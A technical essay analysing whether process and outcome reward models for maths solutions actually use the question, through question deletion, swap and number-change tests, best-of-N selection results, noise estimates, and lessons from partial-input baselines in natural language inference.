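For five of the six models, swapping in a related prompt lowered scores less than swapping in a random one, and for Tulu-3 the two lowered scores about equally. A further test on some of the prompts included variants that the researchers call sub-questions, which lowered scores by 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations. In every model, this was much less than the drop for random prompts. In the PRM results, by contrast, a nearly matching question lowered scores more than an unrelated one.

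This doesn't refute the local-contradiction hypothesis, because a response can be partly helpful but is mostly either correct or incorrect. A response that explains how to prune both roses and apple trees is still fairly useful to somebody who asked only about roses, so it should get only a small penalty. When the distance in Jeff's problem changes, the answer of 30 miles is wrong and should get no partial credit.

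The two kinds of reward model also differ in their training and in what they judge. Three of the chat models learned from people's preferences between responses and the other three from numerical ratings, rather than from labels of correctness. Their prompts cover many subjects, and a response's value depends mostly on whether it does what the user asked. A worked solution contains more evidence of its own quality, because anyone can check its arithmetic without seeing the question. A step classifier can therefore judge quality better from the solution alone than a chat model can from the response alone.

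The comparison shows that networks of about the same size as the PRMs, also with a small scoring head on top of an ordinary language model, can learn to give low scores to text that follows an unrelated prompt. If Qwen's PRM gives high scores to many solutions paired with unrelated questions, the reason is more likely to be its training than the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter network.

One of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training experiments supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on HelpSteer2 with different labels, then repeated the random-prompt test, with five training runs for each setting. When the labels were full ratings, a 0.6-billion-parameter model's scores fell by 2.51 standard deviations on average. When the labels were only 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, scores fell by 0.71 standard deviations, and the share of responses that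 scored highest under their own prompt dropped from 96% to 60%.

Step classifiers also learn from labels of 1 and 0, so this result may apply to them. But the gap was much smaller for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose scores fell by 2.75 with full ratings and 1.95 with binary labels. The labels also recorded which of two responses people preferred, not whether a step was correct, and the training used squared error instead of cross-entropy.

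Input to a chat reward model should usually end with a special marker. In the same paper, leaving it out shrank the penalty for a random prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five core models that use one. URM's penalty fell from 3.25 to 0.28. A formatting mistake can thus make a model that responds strongly to the wrong prompt appear to hardly respond at all. Step classifiers also have format requirements, such as the marker after each step, so a weak response to a swap is convincing only if the input had the right format.

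### Newer reasoning reward models

No one appears to have published a deletion or swap test on a reasoning reward model released since mid-2025, or on one that writes out a critique before giving a score. Every reasoning reward model in these tests was available by early 2025, and none has more than about 8 billion parameters. In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues still described the Skywork and Qwen models as the frontier of open PRMs for mathematics.

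The closest evidence comes from three open language models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used as judges, asking each to rate helpfulness from 1 to 5. When random prompts replaced the original ones in HelpSteer, the ratings fell by 2.92 standard deviations for Qwen3-8B, 2.24 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2.06 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each rating was an average of the five digits weighted by their probabilities, so the judges wrote no reasoning first. For two newer closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the paper reports results with a fixed instruction in place of the prompt but not with a wrong prompt.

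A reward model that writes a critique may do better on a swapped question than a step classifier. If the critique begins by restating what the question asks, it will mention "the length of the red rope" just before it turns to Jeff's walk, and the rest of the critique can build on that mismatch. A step classifier has to detect the mismatch in a single pass, without generating any text. But a critique that starts by checking the first step, 3 + 3 = 6, would miss the swap just as easily.

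## How well the model still picks the best solution without the question

A developer who keeps one solution out of sixteen doesn't need accurate scores, as long as a correct solution scores highest. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how much each alteration changes the ranking of the solutions, and how often the top-ranked solution is correct.

### Rank correlation

They compared the orders with Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score with its rank among the $N$ solutions to the same question. If $d_i$ is the difference between solution $i$'s ranks before and after the alteration, and no scores tie, the correlation is

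$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

Suppose a reward model ranks four solutions A, B, C, D when it sees the question and B, A, C, D when it doesn't. Two ranks have changed by 1, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The order A, B, D, C also gives 0.8. If the developer keeps the top-ranked solution, only the first change affects the choice, and it does harm only if A is right and B is wrong.

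In this test, the 1.5B Skywork model ranked 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions to each question from MATH500 and OlympiadBench. At every $N$, deleting the question changed the order least. Removing the first half of the steps gave a much lower correlation with the original order, and swapping the question also changed the order noticeably. The paper plots these results, like the changes in scores, without giving values in the text.

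The correlation after deletion also rose with $N$, which Xu and colleagues interpret as more consistent ranking in larger sets. At least part of the rise is probably arithmetic. For solutions drawn independently, the expected correlation is

$$E[\rho_N] = \frac{3\tau + (N-2)\rho_\infty}{N+1},$$

where $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation in an unlimited supply of solutions. The other quantity, $\tau$, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. When two sets of scores broadly agree, $\rho_\infty$ is usually larger than $\tau$, so the expected correlation grows with $N$. For example, $\tau = 0.71$ and $\rho_\infty = 0.89$ give 0.78 for four solutions and 0.87 for 32, although the reward model behaves the same way throughout.

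### Accuracy of the selected solutions

Best-of-N selection is a more practical test because it measures how often the selected solution has the right final answer. The table shows the gain over a single attempt in percentage points, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. Each gain is for the largest $N$ that Xu and colleagues tried with that reward model.

| Reward model | Solver | N | Accuracy of a single attempt | Gain with the question | Gain after deletion | Gain after a swap |
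|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| RLHFlow ORM | Llama 1B | 8 | 24.8% | 10.4 | 7.4 | −0.8 |
| RLHFlow PRM | Llama 1B | 8 | 24.8% | 8.2 | 6.3 | −1.6 |

(The 0.3 comes from the paper's printed average of 64.7%. The four accuracies behind that average actually give 64.5%, so the gain should be 0.1.)

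Xu and colleagues call the effect of deleting the question "relatively minor" for the Qwen solver, citing the first row, where accuracy falls by 0.4 points, from 66.5% to 66.1%. The drop is small relative to total accuracy, but it is about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection with the reward model had added.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses a similar measure called recovery, which is the gain over random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best candidate. To isolate the effect of deleting the question, we can instead divide a reward model's gain without the question by its gain with it. Skywork 1.5B keeps 81% of its gain, Skywork 7B 93%, the ORM 71% and the RLHFlow PRM 77%.

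The ORM thus lost over a quarter of its gain. Its average accuracy was 32.2% without the question, 32.2% without the first half of the steps, and 32.6% without the last half. These results don't fit the claim that the question matters less than the steps. Yet Xu and colleagues describe the degradation for the Llama solver, too, as "only minor".

### Why the Skywork runs had little to lose

Zhang and colleagues had the same two Skywork models choose among eight solutions from the same 7B solver. Across GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, average accuracy was 65.9% with the smaller model and 66.6% with the larger. A perfect selector would have reached 74.8%, the share of questions for which at least one of the eight solutions was right. Compared with the 64.4% that Xu and colleagues reported for a single attempt, the smaller model achieved only about a seventh of the possible gain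 and the larger about a fifth.

Majority voting did better than either, at 67.4%. It picks the most common final answer among the eight solutions and needs no reward model.

The gains are also small because the solver is strong. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes an RLHFlow PRM trained on DeepSeek data, apparently the same one used in Xu and colleagues' Llama experiment. It averaged 66.7% with the Qwen solver, a gain of a little over 2 points, compared with a gain of 8.2 points with the Llama solver. A strong solver tends to get all its attempts right on easy questions and all of them wrong on very hard ones, so choosing among them makes no difference in either case.

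Xu and colleagues changed the solver and the reward models together, so their tables can't show why deleting the question lowered results by more points in the Llama runs. The RLHFlow models may depend more on the question, or a 1-billion-parameter solver may misread questions more often, producing mistakes that no scorer could find without the question. Testing the Skywork models on the Llama solutions would help separate these explanations.

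### How much of the difference is noise

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, so small differences in accuracy can arise by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the usual standard error for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 85% on the 500 questions of MATH500, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/500} \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 percentage points. Wang found that on many benchmarks the difference in accuracy between two models tested on the same questions has about the same standard error.

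The error should be smaller here if both selections come from the same set of solutions, because they will often agree. Only questions where one selection is right and the other is wrong contribute to the difference. If these make up a share $f$ of the $n$ questions, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{f/n}$. With $f = 5\%$, the standard error on MATH500 is still about 1 point.

At $N = 16$, Skywork 1.5B's selections on MATH500 were 85.4% correct with the question, 86.0% without it and 85.0% with a swapped question. These differences are too small to interpret, although the model chose correct solutions more often without the question than with it at all three values of $N$. Its best result, 87.0%, came at $N = 8$ after Xu and colleagues removed the last half of every solution, including the final answer. With complete solutions, it reached 84.6%. Removing the answers is unlikely to have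 helped, so differences of 2 points on this benchmark are probably mostly noise.

Averaging over four benchmarks reduces the sampling error a bit. If each had 500 questions, the standard error of the average would be about 0.9 points for the Qwen solver. The drops from deleting the question, 0.4 points for one Skywork model and 0.2 for the other, are well below that.

The 93% for Skywork 7B is particularly sensitive to one benchmark, Minerva Math. Without the question, accuracy at $N = 16$ rose by 2.6 points on Minerva Math but fell by 2.0 on MATH500, 0.8 on GSM8K and 0.5 on OlympiadBench. Leaving out Minerva Math reduces the share kept from 93% to 67%.

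The drop in accuracy is much clearer for the Llama solver. On GSM8K, 74.7% of the ORM's selections were correct with the question and 68.6% without it. If Xu and colleagues used the full test set of 1,319 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the 6.1-point drop is nearly five times that.

The next table adds up the points that selection gained with the full input across the values of $N$, so that the estimates depend less on any one run. It shows the percentage of that total that each alteration removed. The calculation uses the individual benchmark accuracies, which also avoids the errors in the printed averages.

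| Alteration | Gain lost, two Skywork models (N = 4, 8, 16) | Gain lost, two RLHFlow models (N = 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Question deletion | 23% | 24% |
| First half of the steps removed | 49% | 28% |
| Last half of the steps removed | 81% | 26% |
| Question swap | 87% | 112% |

Deleting the question reduced the gain by about a quarter for each pair of reward models. The runs aren't fully independent, since they share questions and perhaps solutions, so the close match between 23% and 24% may be a coincidence. But deletion lowered the average accuracy in all ten combinations of reward model and $N$, so the loss is unlikely to be pure noise, even for Skywork.

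For selection, the "minimal impact" mainly reflects how few points the Skywork models could lose. The stronger claim, that the steps matter more than the question, holds for the Skywork models but hardly at all for the RLHFlow models.

Checking format alone would not have preserved the three quarters of the gain that remain without the question. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a program that checks only format on 512 GSM8K questions, with 32 solutions to each from a base model of about 1 billion parameters. The program selected a right answer 21.3% of the time, compared with 20.9% for a single sample and 77.2% for perfect selection. The RLHFlow ORM, by contrast, raised the Llama solver's accuracy on GSM8K from 54.0% to 68.6% without the question, so its scores must reflect something in the solutions that correlates with correctness.

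These percentages measure only whether the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. When they tested PRMs on such solutions with the question present, Skywork 7B found the faulty step in 28% of cases on average, and the RLHFlow PRM in 10%. If deleting the question made a PRM worse at finding these faults, its selection accuracy might not fall at all.

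### Which wrong question each solution received

Swapping the question removed nearly all the gain for three of the four reward models at the largest $N$. Xu and colleagues say the swap caused the largest drop for both Skywork models, but for the smaller one, removing the last half of the steps caused at least as large a drop at every $N$.

Xu and colleagues say only that they shuffled the questions and their solutions to break up the original pairs. They could have given all $N$ solutions to one question the same wrong question, or given each solution its own wrong question. These procedures test different things, so it is unclear whether the reward models detected the mismatch.

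To see why, write the log-odds of a score as the sum of three parts:

$$\log\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{1-r_\theta(x,y)} = q(y) + c(x) + m(x,y).$$

Here $q(y)$ depends only on the solution, and $c(x)$ depends only on the question, for example through an estimate of its difficulty. The last part, $m(x,y)$, depends on how the solution and question fit together, so a model needs it to check a solution against its question.

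Suppose a reward model has no such part, so $m = 0$ for every pair. Suppose also that a right solution has $q = 2$ and a wrong one $q = 1$, and that an easy question adds 2 while a hard one subtracts 2.

| Wrong questions in the input | Score of the right solution | Score of the wrong solution | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same easy question for both | 0.98 | 0.95 | right |
| The same hard question for both | 0.50 | 0.27 | right |
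| A hard one for the right solution, an easy one for the wrong solution | 0.50 | 0.95 | wrong |

If all the solutions are paired with the same wrong question, this model's selections don't change, and any loss of accuracy in a real model would have to come from $m$. Selection gets worse when each solution is paired with a different wrong question, even though the model never compares a solution with its question. This is because the selection then depends partly on which solution happened to be paired with the easier question.

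The swap results are therefore ambiguous. If all $N$ solutions shared a question, the results are good evidence that the reward models respond to the match between question and solution. If each solution had its own question, some of the loss could come from $c(x)$, and the results are weaker evidence that the models check solutions against the question. Changes in individual scores under a swap are ambiguous for a similar reason. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, replacing $x$ with $x'$ also replaces $c(x)$ with $c(x')$.

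After a swap, the RLHFlow models' selections were slightly worse than a single attempt, even though a selector with no useful information should do about as well as random choice. Noise could explain the ORM's −0.8, since the standard error of the average is again about 0.9 if each benchmark has 500 questions. The PRM's −1.6 is harder to attribute to noise, particularly because its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.0% to 50.0% at $N = 8$.

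One possible reason is temperature. Xu and colleagues sampled the best-of-N solutions at 0.8 but give no temperature for the single attempt. If it was lower, the single attempt could be more accurate than a random one of the eight, and the real gain from selection would be larger than the first table shows. If we use the accuracy after a swap as the accuracy of random choice, deleting the question removes about 27% of the ORM's gain at $N = 8$ instead of 29%, and about 20% of the PRM's gain instead of 24%.

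### What cancels when all the solutions answer one question

When every solution comes with its original question, $c(x)$ adds the same amount to the log-odds of every candidate. The scores change, but their order doesn't. (This is exact when the last or lowest step score stands for the solution. Multiplying the step scores can change the order, because a shift affects long solutions more.)

Deleting the question replaces $c(x)$ with a constant. A reward model could therefore lose its whole estimate of difficulty and still select the same solutions, with a rank correlation of 1. Neither of Xu and colleagues' ranking tests would detect this use of the question. They would detect the loss of $m(x,y)$, the part that checks the solution against the question, if that loss changed the order.

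Removing the question matters when a developer compares solutions to different questions, for example to filter training data. Suppose a tidy solution to an easy question scores 0.95 and an equally tidy solution to an olympiad problem scores 0.50, because the reward model has learned that tidy olympiad solutions are often wrong. A cutoff of 0.9 would keep only the first. If the two solutions have the same $q(y)$ and $m$ is 0, they get the same score without their questions, so no cutoff can separate them.

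Ranking answers to one prompt and comparing answers across prompts are separate abilities, and a single measure can mix them together. Landesberg had the language model GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings. The correlation was only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both, so much of the apparent agreement came from both sets of scores being higher for some prompts than for others. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores recovered just 21% of the possible gain.

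Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the opposite case, where the ranking within each prompt stays the same and only the comparison across prompts changes. They used the same six chat reward models as in their wrong-prompt test, on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each and helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. From each score they subtracted the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written separately by language models. The subtraction can't change which response best-of-N selects for a prompt. But when they pooled all the responses and kept the highest-scoring 30%, the average helpfulness of the kept responses was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than with the original scores. In the worst case it fell from 3.27 to 2.94. Random selection would have given 2.83, so the subtraction removed about three quarters of the benefit of using the reward model.

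## What these tests can and cannot prove

The argument that a reward model ignores the question is based on the finding that deleting the question barely changes the score. On this argument, the score doesn't depend on what the question is, so the model would also give a high score to a good solution to a different question.

If a reward model's score doesn't depend on the question, changing the question can't change the score. But deleting the question may not show whether the score depends on it, because the deletion may not remove the information in the question, and a network may treat an input without a question differently from every input that has one.

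### A solution usually contains its question

Jeff's solution repeats the 3 miles and the 5 trips, so deleting his question removes little information.

In probability terms, the ideal score without a question is an average over the questions that the solution could have come from:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid y) = \sum_x P(x \mid y)\, P(\text{correct} \mid x, y).$$

Here $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability, within some collection of questions and solutions, that solution $y$ belongs to question $x$. If the solution restates the givens, nearly all of this probability falls on one question, and the sum is close to $P(\text{correct} \mid x, y)$. The exception is a solution that restates the givens wrongly. Its text matches a different question from the one asked, so its ideal score without the question is high even though the solution is wrong.

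Suppose 800 of 1,000 solutions are right, 180 contain a visible error such as a wrong sum, and 20 misread the question but are otherwise flawless. Two checkers both catch every visible error. One also compares the solution with the question when one is provided, while the other never sees the question.

| Input | Solutions it should accept | Checker that uses the question | Checker that never sees it |
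|---|---|---|---|
| Each solution with its own question | 800 | accepts 800 (100% accurate) | accepts 820 (98% accurate) |
| Question deletion | undefined | accepts 820 | accepts 820 |
| Every question swapped for an unrelated one | 0 | accepts 0 (100% accurate) | accepts the same 820 (18% accurate) |

Deleting the question changes only 20 of the first checker's 1,000 verdicts, even though that checker uses the question perfectly. The swap distinguishes the two checkers.

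The same holds for scores between 0 and 1. Without questions, the 820 solutions with no visible error should each get 800/820, or about 0.976. Deletion then lowers the scores of the 800 right solutions by 0.024 and raises those of the 20 misreadings by 0.976. The average absolute change is

$$\frac{800 \times 0.024 + 20 \times 0.976}{1000} \approx 0.04.$$

So a perfect reward model could also produce the plots that Xu and colleagues describe, with nearly all the changes close to 0.

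In this example the rises and falls cancel, so the average signed change is 0. Skywork's mean fall of 0.20 in the test by Tiwari and colleagues is larger than lost information alone would suggest. The comparison is loose, though, because their benchmark has its own mix of right and wrong solutions. The unfamiliar input may have caused part of the fall.

### How often solvers misread the question

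The example assumes 20 misreadings, but an actual count can now replace that number. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set. They excluded answers that hit a length limit and classified the remaining 583 wrong answers by hand.

| How the solver misunderstood the problem | Cases |
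|---|---|
| Ignored a condition | 53 |
| Added a condition | 31 |
| Misinterpreted a condition | 27 |
| Misread a range, quantity or comparison | 5 |
| Misread a figure, table or graph | 69 |

The first four rows add up to 116 misreadings, which is 20% of the wrong answers and 23 per 1,000 problems, close to the assumed 20. Including figures and tables raises the rate to 37 per 1,000. At these rates, a checker that never saw the question but caught every other error would be 96% to 98% accurate.

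These counts are probably a little high as an estimate of errors that can't be seen in the solution alone. Some answers have more than one label, so a misreading may come with a visible error. A solver can also copy a condition correctly in its first step and forget it later, which leaves a visible contradiction in the solution.

An example from Yoshida and colleagues shows a misreading that leaves no such trace. The problem asks for the smallest number of eggs a friend could have if he has at least 200 and one is left over whether he packs them in twelves or in thirteens. The solver restates the problem without the 200, works out that the number must be one more than a multiple of 156, and answers 157 instead of 313. If the problem had said at least 100 eggs, the same solution would be correct.

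The share of failures that come from misreading the question varies widely with the solver and the questions. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes 30% of 300 failures, drawn equally from six benchmarks, to misunderstanding the problem. In *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026), DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B worked on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, that had been rewritten as stories. About 80% of their failures came from turning the story into the wrong mathematics. DeepSeek R1, for instance, missed that a limit of six rotations a minute means each rotation takes at least 10 seconds. The 80% figure covers only problems that the same model had solved in their original form, which excludes most other kinds of failure, and GPT-5 classified the failures.

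In other tests, however, most errors were not misreadings of the question. Three experts read 137 wrong answers to engineering problems for the current version of *EngTrace* (2025), and calculation slips made up most of the errors by GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic financial questions, has a separate error category for answers to a different question. Three other categories cover 90% of GPT-5's accounting errors, so this one can cover at most 10%.

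A reward model that ignored the question would lose little accuracy on plainly worded problems but could lose much more on problems told as long stories. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this loss. At the rate Yoshida and colleagues found, a model solving each of the 500 problems in MATH500 once would misread the text about a dozen times.

### An older debate about partial inputs

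Researchers in language understanding debated the same inference before anyone applied it to reasoning reward models. Their main example was natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The premise corresponds to the question and the hypothesis to the solution.

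In 2018, several groups found that models trained on the hypotheses alone did much better than chance. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. Words such as "sleeping" often appeared in hypotheses that contradicted their premises.

A partial-input baseline is a new model trained on only part of the input, so its result measures how well that part alone predicts the labels in the data. Here, the baseline would be a reward model trained on solutions without questions. Question deletion is a different test because it removes the question from the input to a finished model that was trained on both questions and solutions.

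In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) warned that a dataset can still contain shortcuts when a partial-input baseline fails. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination revealed the label. A model that saw both could get every label right without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder version in SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs based on image captions. A model that saw only the hypothesis was 70.1% accurate. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. In one example, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy is crying. Children in captions tend to smile at cameras, so the noun suggests a contradiction even though a boy can cry in front of a camera.

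The same caution applies when a reward model's score falls sharply after a change to the question. A network that only detected conflicting numbers would give a much lower score when Jeff's 3 miles became 8. It would still accept the answer of 157 eggs, because the solution never mentions the 200 and so doesn't conflict with it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, examined the opposite mistake of concluding from a successful baseline that ordinary models ignore the rest of the input. They trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI and got 70% accuracy from hypotheses alone and 91% from full premise-hypothesis pairs. They then picked examples that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model got right, and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label.

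In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this because she is walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, which implies the hypothesis. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

The full-input models mostly did not ignore the context. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 600 examples, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset, by editing the context to change the correct label while keeping the hypothesis the same. Accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% for the change from neutral to implied. Average accuracy on the SNLI half was 73%, well below the usual 91%. The hypothesis may still have misled the model at times, though the edited examples could also be harder. Srikanth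 and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they indicate that a model might be ignoring the context but don't prove that it is.

Of the reward model tests, the number change is closest to this experiment, and the large drop in Qwen's scores is the same kind of result.

### Swapping instead of deleting

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reject the idea of testing a trained model by deleting half its input and checking whether the prediction stays the same. The result depends both on how much the model relies on the missing half and on how it behaves with inputs unlike any in its training, and the test can't separate the two.

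Deleting the question from a reward model's input leaves the input in an odd format, which makes either result hard to interpret. The score may stay high only because the model tends to give odd inputs high scores, or it may fall because of the format rather than the missing information.

The replacement that Elazar and colleagues propose is the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. For natural language inference it works as follows.

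1. Keep only the examples for which the model predicts something other than "neutral".
2. Replace each premise with the premise of another example chosen at random, which should make "neutral" the right label.
3. Count how often the prediction changes, averaged over five replacements per example.

The model still receives a familiar kind of premise and hypothesis, and only their pairing is new. The test excludes examples that the model already called neutral, because its answer isn't expected to change on those.

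Results depended heavily on the dataset. Fine-tuned models changed 97% to 100% of their predictions on one inference dataset, RTE, but only 47% to 82% on another, MNLI. On reading comprehension they changed more than 95%, even though partial-input baselines beat always guessing the most common label by 32 to 71 percentage points. So part of the input can be enough to predict many answers without the trained model relying on that part alone.

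The question swap is this test applied to reward models, with "wrong" in place of "neutral". But Xu et al. and Tiwari et al. report changes over all solutions, including those that initially scored low and had no room to fall. A closer equivalent would keep only solutions that score above 0.5, pair each with several unrelated questions, and report the share that drops below 0.5.

Elazar and colleagues also point out that a model can pass their test by checking whether the two halves share words. Jeff's solution shares hardly any with the question about a red rope. If a reward model still gives it a high score, the model is clearly not checking whether the solution fits the question. A low score doesn't prove that it is checking, because the score may only reflect that the question never mentions Jeff.

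The test also assumes that a random replacement changes the right label. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 examples per dataset by hand and found that this held for at least 92% in every dataset except SNLI, where it held for 70%. Many SNLI captions describe similar people, so two random sentences can easily contradict each other, and the researchers dropped the dataset. With maths questions, a program can at least check that the old final answer isn't also the answer to the new question.

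### Is "consistency" a fair name?

Xu and colleagues claim in their title that reward models identify consistency, not causality. Yet the target in their paper is the probability that a solution is correct given its question, and a solution can't be correct unless it fits the question. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes this explicit for single steps by counting a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the preceding context, which begins with the question. If Jeff works 8 miles away in the question, a first step that uses 3 miles instead is wrong because it is inconsistent with the question.

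Xu and colleagues use "consistency" to mean two different things. When they discuss deletion, they mean that the solution agrees with itself. When they discuss swaps and changed numbers, they mean that the solution agrees with the question, and they call this kind of consistency crucial for selecting good solutions. Because they use one word for both, evidence that a reward model compares the solution with the question can be taken as support for the claim that it doesn't understand the question.

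The term "causality" doesn't help much either. The usual way to test whether one thing has a causal effect on another is to change the first and hold everything else fixed. A question swap changes only the question, and the scores change. Elazar and colleagues took the idea for their test from the literature on causal inference.

A better version of the complaint is that agreement with the question is only part of correctness. A solution can match every number in the question and never contradict itself, but use a theorem that doesn't apply. This was the most common single error in the data from Yoshida and colleagues, with 77 cases. A solution can also answer a slightly different question, as with the eggs. A reward model that only matched names and numbers would miss both errors.

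Tiwari and colleagues summarize Xu and colleagues' finding as a reliance on "shallow consistency cues". I think the word "shallow" matters most, because deleting the question or swapping in an unrelated one can't show whether a model's check is shallow or thorough. Showing that requires solutions that look right for their question but are wrong.

### A test that would settle it

One test is to score all four pairings of two questions and their correct solutions, where the questions differ in one condition and have different answers. The egg problem would give these pairings.

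| | Solution ending in 313 | Solution ending in 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Friend has at least 200 eggs | right | wrong |
| Friend has at least 100 eggs | wrong | right |

Every input has a question in the usual place, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the result. The two questions share nearly all their words, so counting shared words won't help a model tell them apart.

The four scores also separate out the part of the score that depends on fit. Call the questions $x$ and $x'$ and their solutions $y$ and $y'$, and write $L(x,y)$ for the log-odds of a score. As before, split it into $q(y)$ for the solution, $c(x)$ for the question and $m(x,y)$ for how they fit together. Add the log-odds of the two right pairings and subtract those of the two wrong ones:

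$$L(x,y) + L(x',y') - L(x,y') - L(x',y) = m(x,y) + m(x',y') - m(x,y') - m(x',y).$$

Each question and each solution appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $q$ and $c$ cancel. If a model never compares the solution with the question, the result is exactly 0, even if it scores one solution or one question much higher than the other.

A positive result isn't enough for practical use. If both right pairings score 0.95 and both wrong ones score 0.80, the result is about 3.1, but a cutoff of 0.5 would accept all four. Researchers should also report the individual scores.

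They should also keep the sign of each score change and separate solutions that were right for the original question from those that were wrong. When the question changes, right solutions should lose their high scores, while wrong solutions of the egg kind should gain if the new question is the one they answer. The gain would be more convincing, because a score can fall for many reasons when something looks odd, but it is hard to see why changing 200 to 100 would raise the score of the 157 solution unless the model had compared the solution with the question. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Tiwari and colleagues tried a change designed to make a wrong solution right. Solutions with a visible error, such as a wrong sum, can serve as a control, since they should score low with either question.

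Deleting the question can be useful in this test if each solution comes in two versions, one that restates the givens and one that starts calculating at once. Deletion should barely change the score of the version with the givens, whether or not the model uses the question. The score of the bare version should change more if the model uses the question, because the model loses information that it can't recover from the solution. The missing question makes the format equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the difference between the two changes is more informative than either alone. However, removing every given is often impossible, since even "6 × 5 = 30" contains Jeff's five trips.

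These tests need harmless edits for comparison. *EST-PRM* (2026) applied edits that shouldn't affect correctness to 4,687 solutions and scored them with five public reward models. Math-Shepherd and Skywork's PRM were most sensitive to position, while Qwen's PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to extra steps. Because the models are sensitive to different edits, each needs its own baseline, such as how much its scores change when someone rewords the question without changing the problem.

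Finding the pairs shouldn't be too hard. The instructions for building *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for PRMs, already allow a language model to modify the question so that a plausible solution becomes wrong. Real misreadings would be closer to what reward models score in practice. The error scheme in *Local Coherence or Global Validity* (2025) could help find them, because it separates false premises, including wrong inferences from the problem description, from false rules and arithmetic errors. With 600 pairs, as many as Srikanth and Rudinger wrote, the margin of error on a percentage would be at most about 4 points.

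A reward model that accepts an answer marked wrong hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the question may be ambiguous. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), some answers marked wrong followed a different but internally consistent interpretation of the problem, and the paper suggests that unclear wording may be to blame. Somebody would have to check the questions for ambiguity before counting the acceptance of such answers as errors.

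The table gives the results to expect from three kinds of reward model.

| Change | Checks the whole question | Only looks for conflicting names and numbers | Never uses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 eggs become 100, solution ends in 157 | rises | stays | stays |
| Jeff's 3 miles become 8 | falls | falls | stays |
| Jeff's "in a week" becomes "in two weeks" | falls | stays | stays |
| Question reworded, same problem | stays | mostly stays | stays |
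| Question deleted, solution restates the givens | mostly stays | stays | stays |
| Question deleted, bare solution | moves | stays | stays |

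## How training can leave the question unused, and how it can be changed

Training data usually pairs each solution with the question it was written for. Mismatched pairs are rare or absent, so a reward model can reach a low loss without checking closely that the solution answers the question. This is probably the main reason that scores change little when the question is swapped, but no published experiment seems to have tested it directly.

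### How developers label the steps

Labels for an ORM are easy to produce, because a program can compare each final answer with the answer key. Individual steps have no answer key, and paying people to mark them is expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human markers with sampling. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimate it as follows.

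1. Take a question with a known answer and a solution that a language model wrote for it.
2. Cut the solution off after the step and have a second language model, the completer, finish it eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the known one.
4. Give the step a hard label of 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise, or a soft label equal to the share that are right.

Suppose Jeff's solution stops after 3 + 3 = 6, and six of the eight completions reach 30 miles. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75.

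Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models for their training data. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained on the hard labels.

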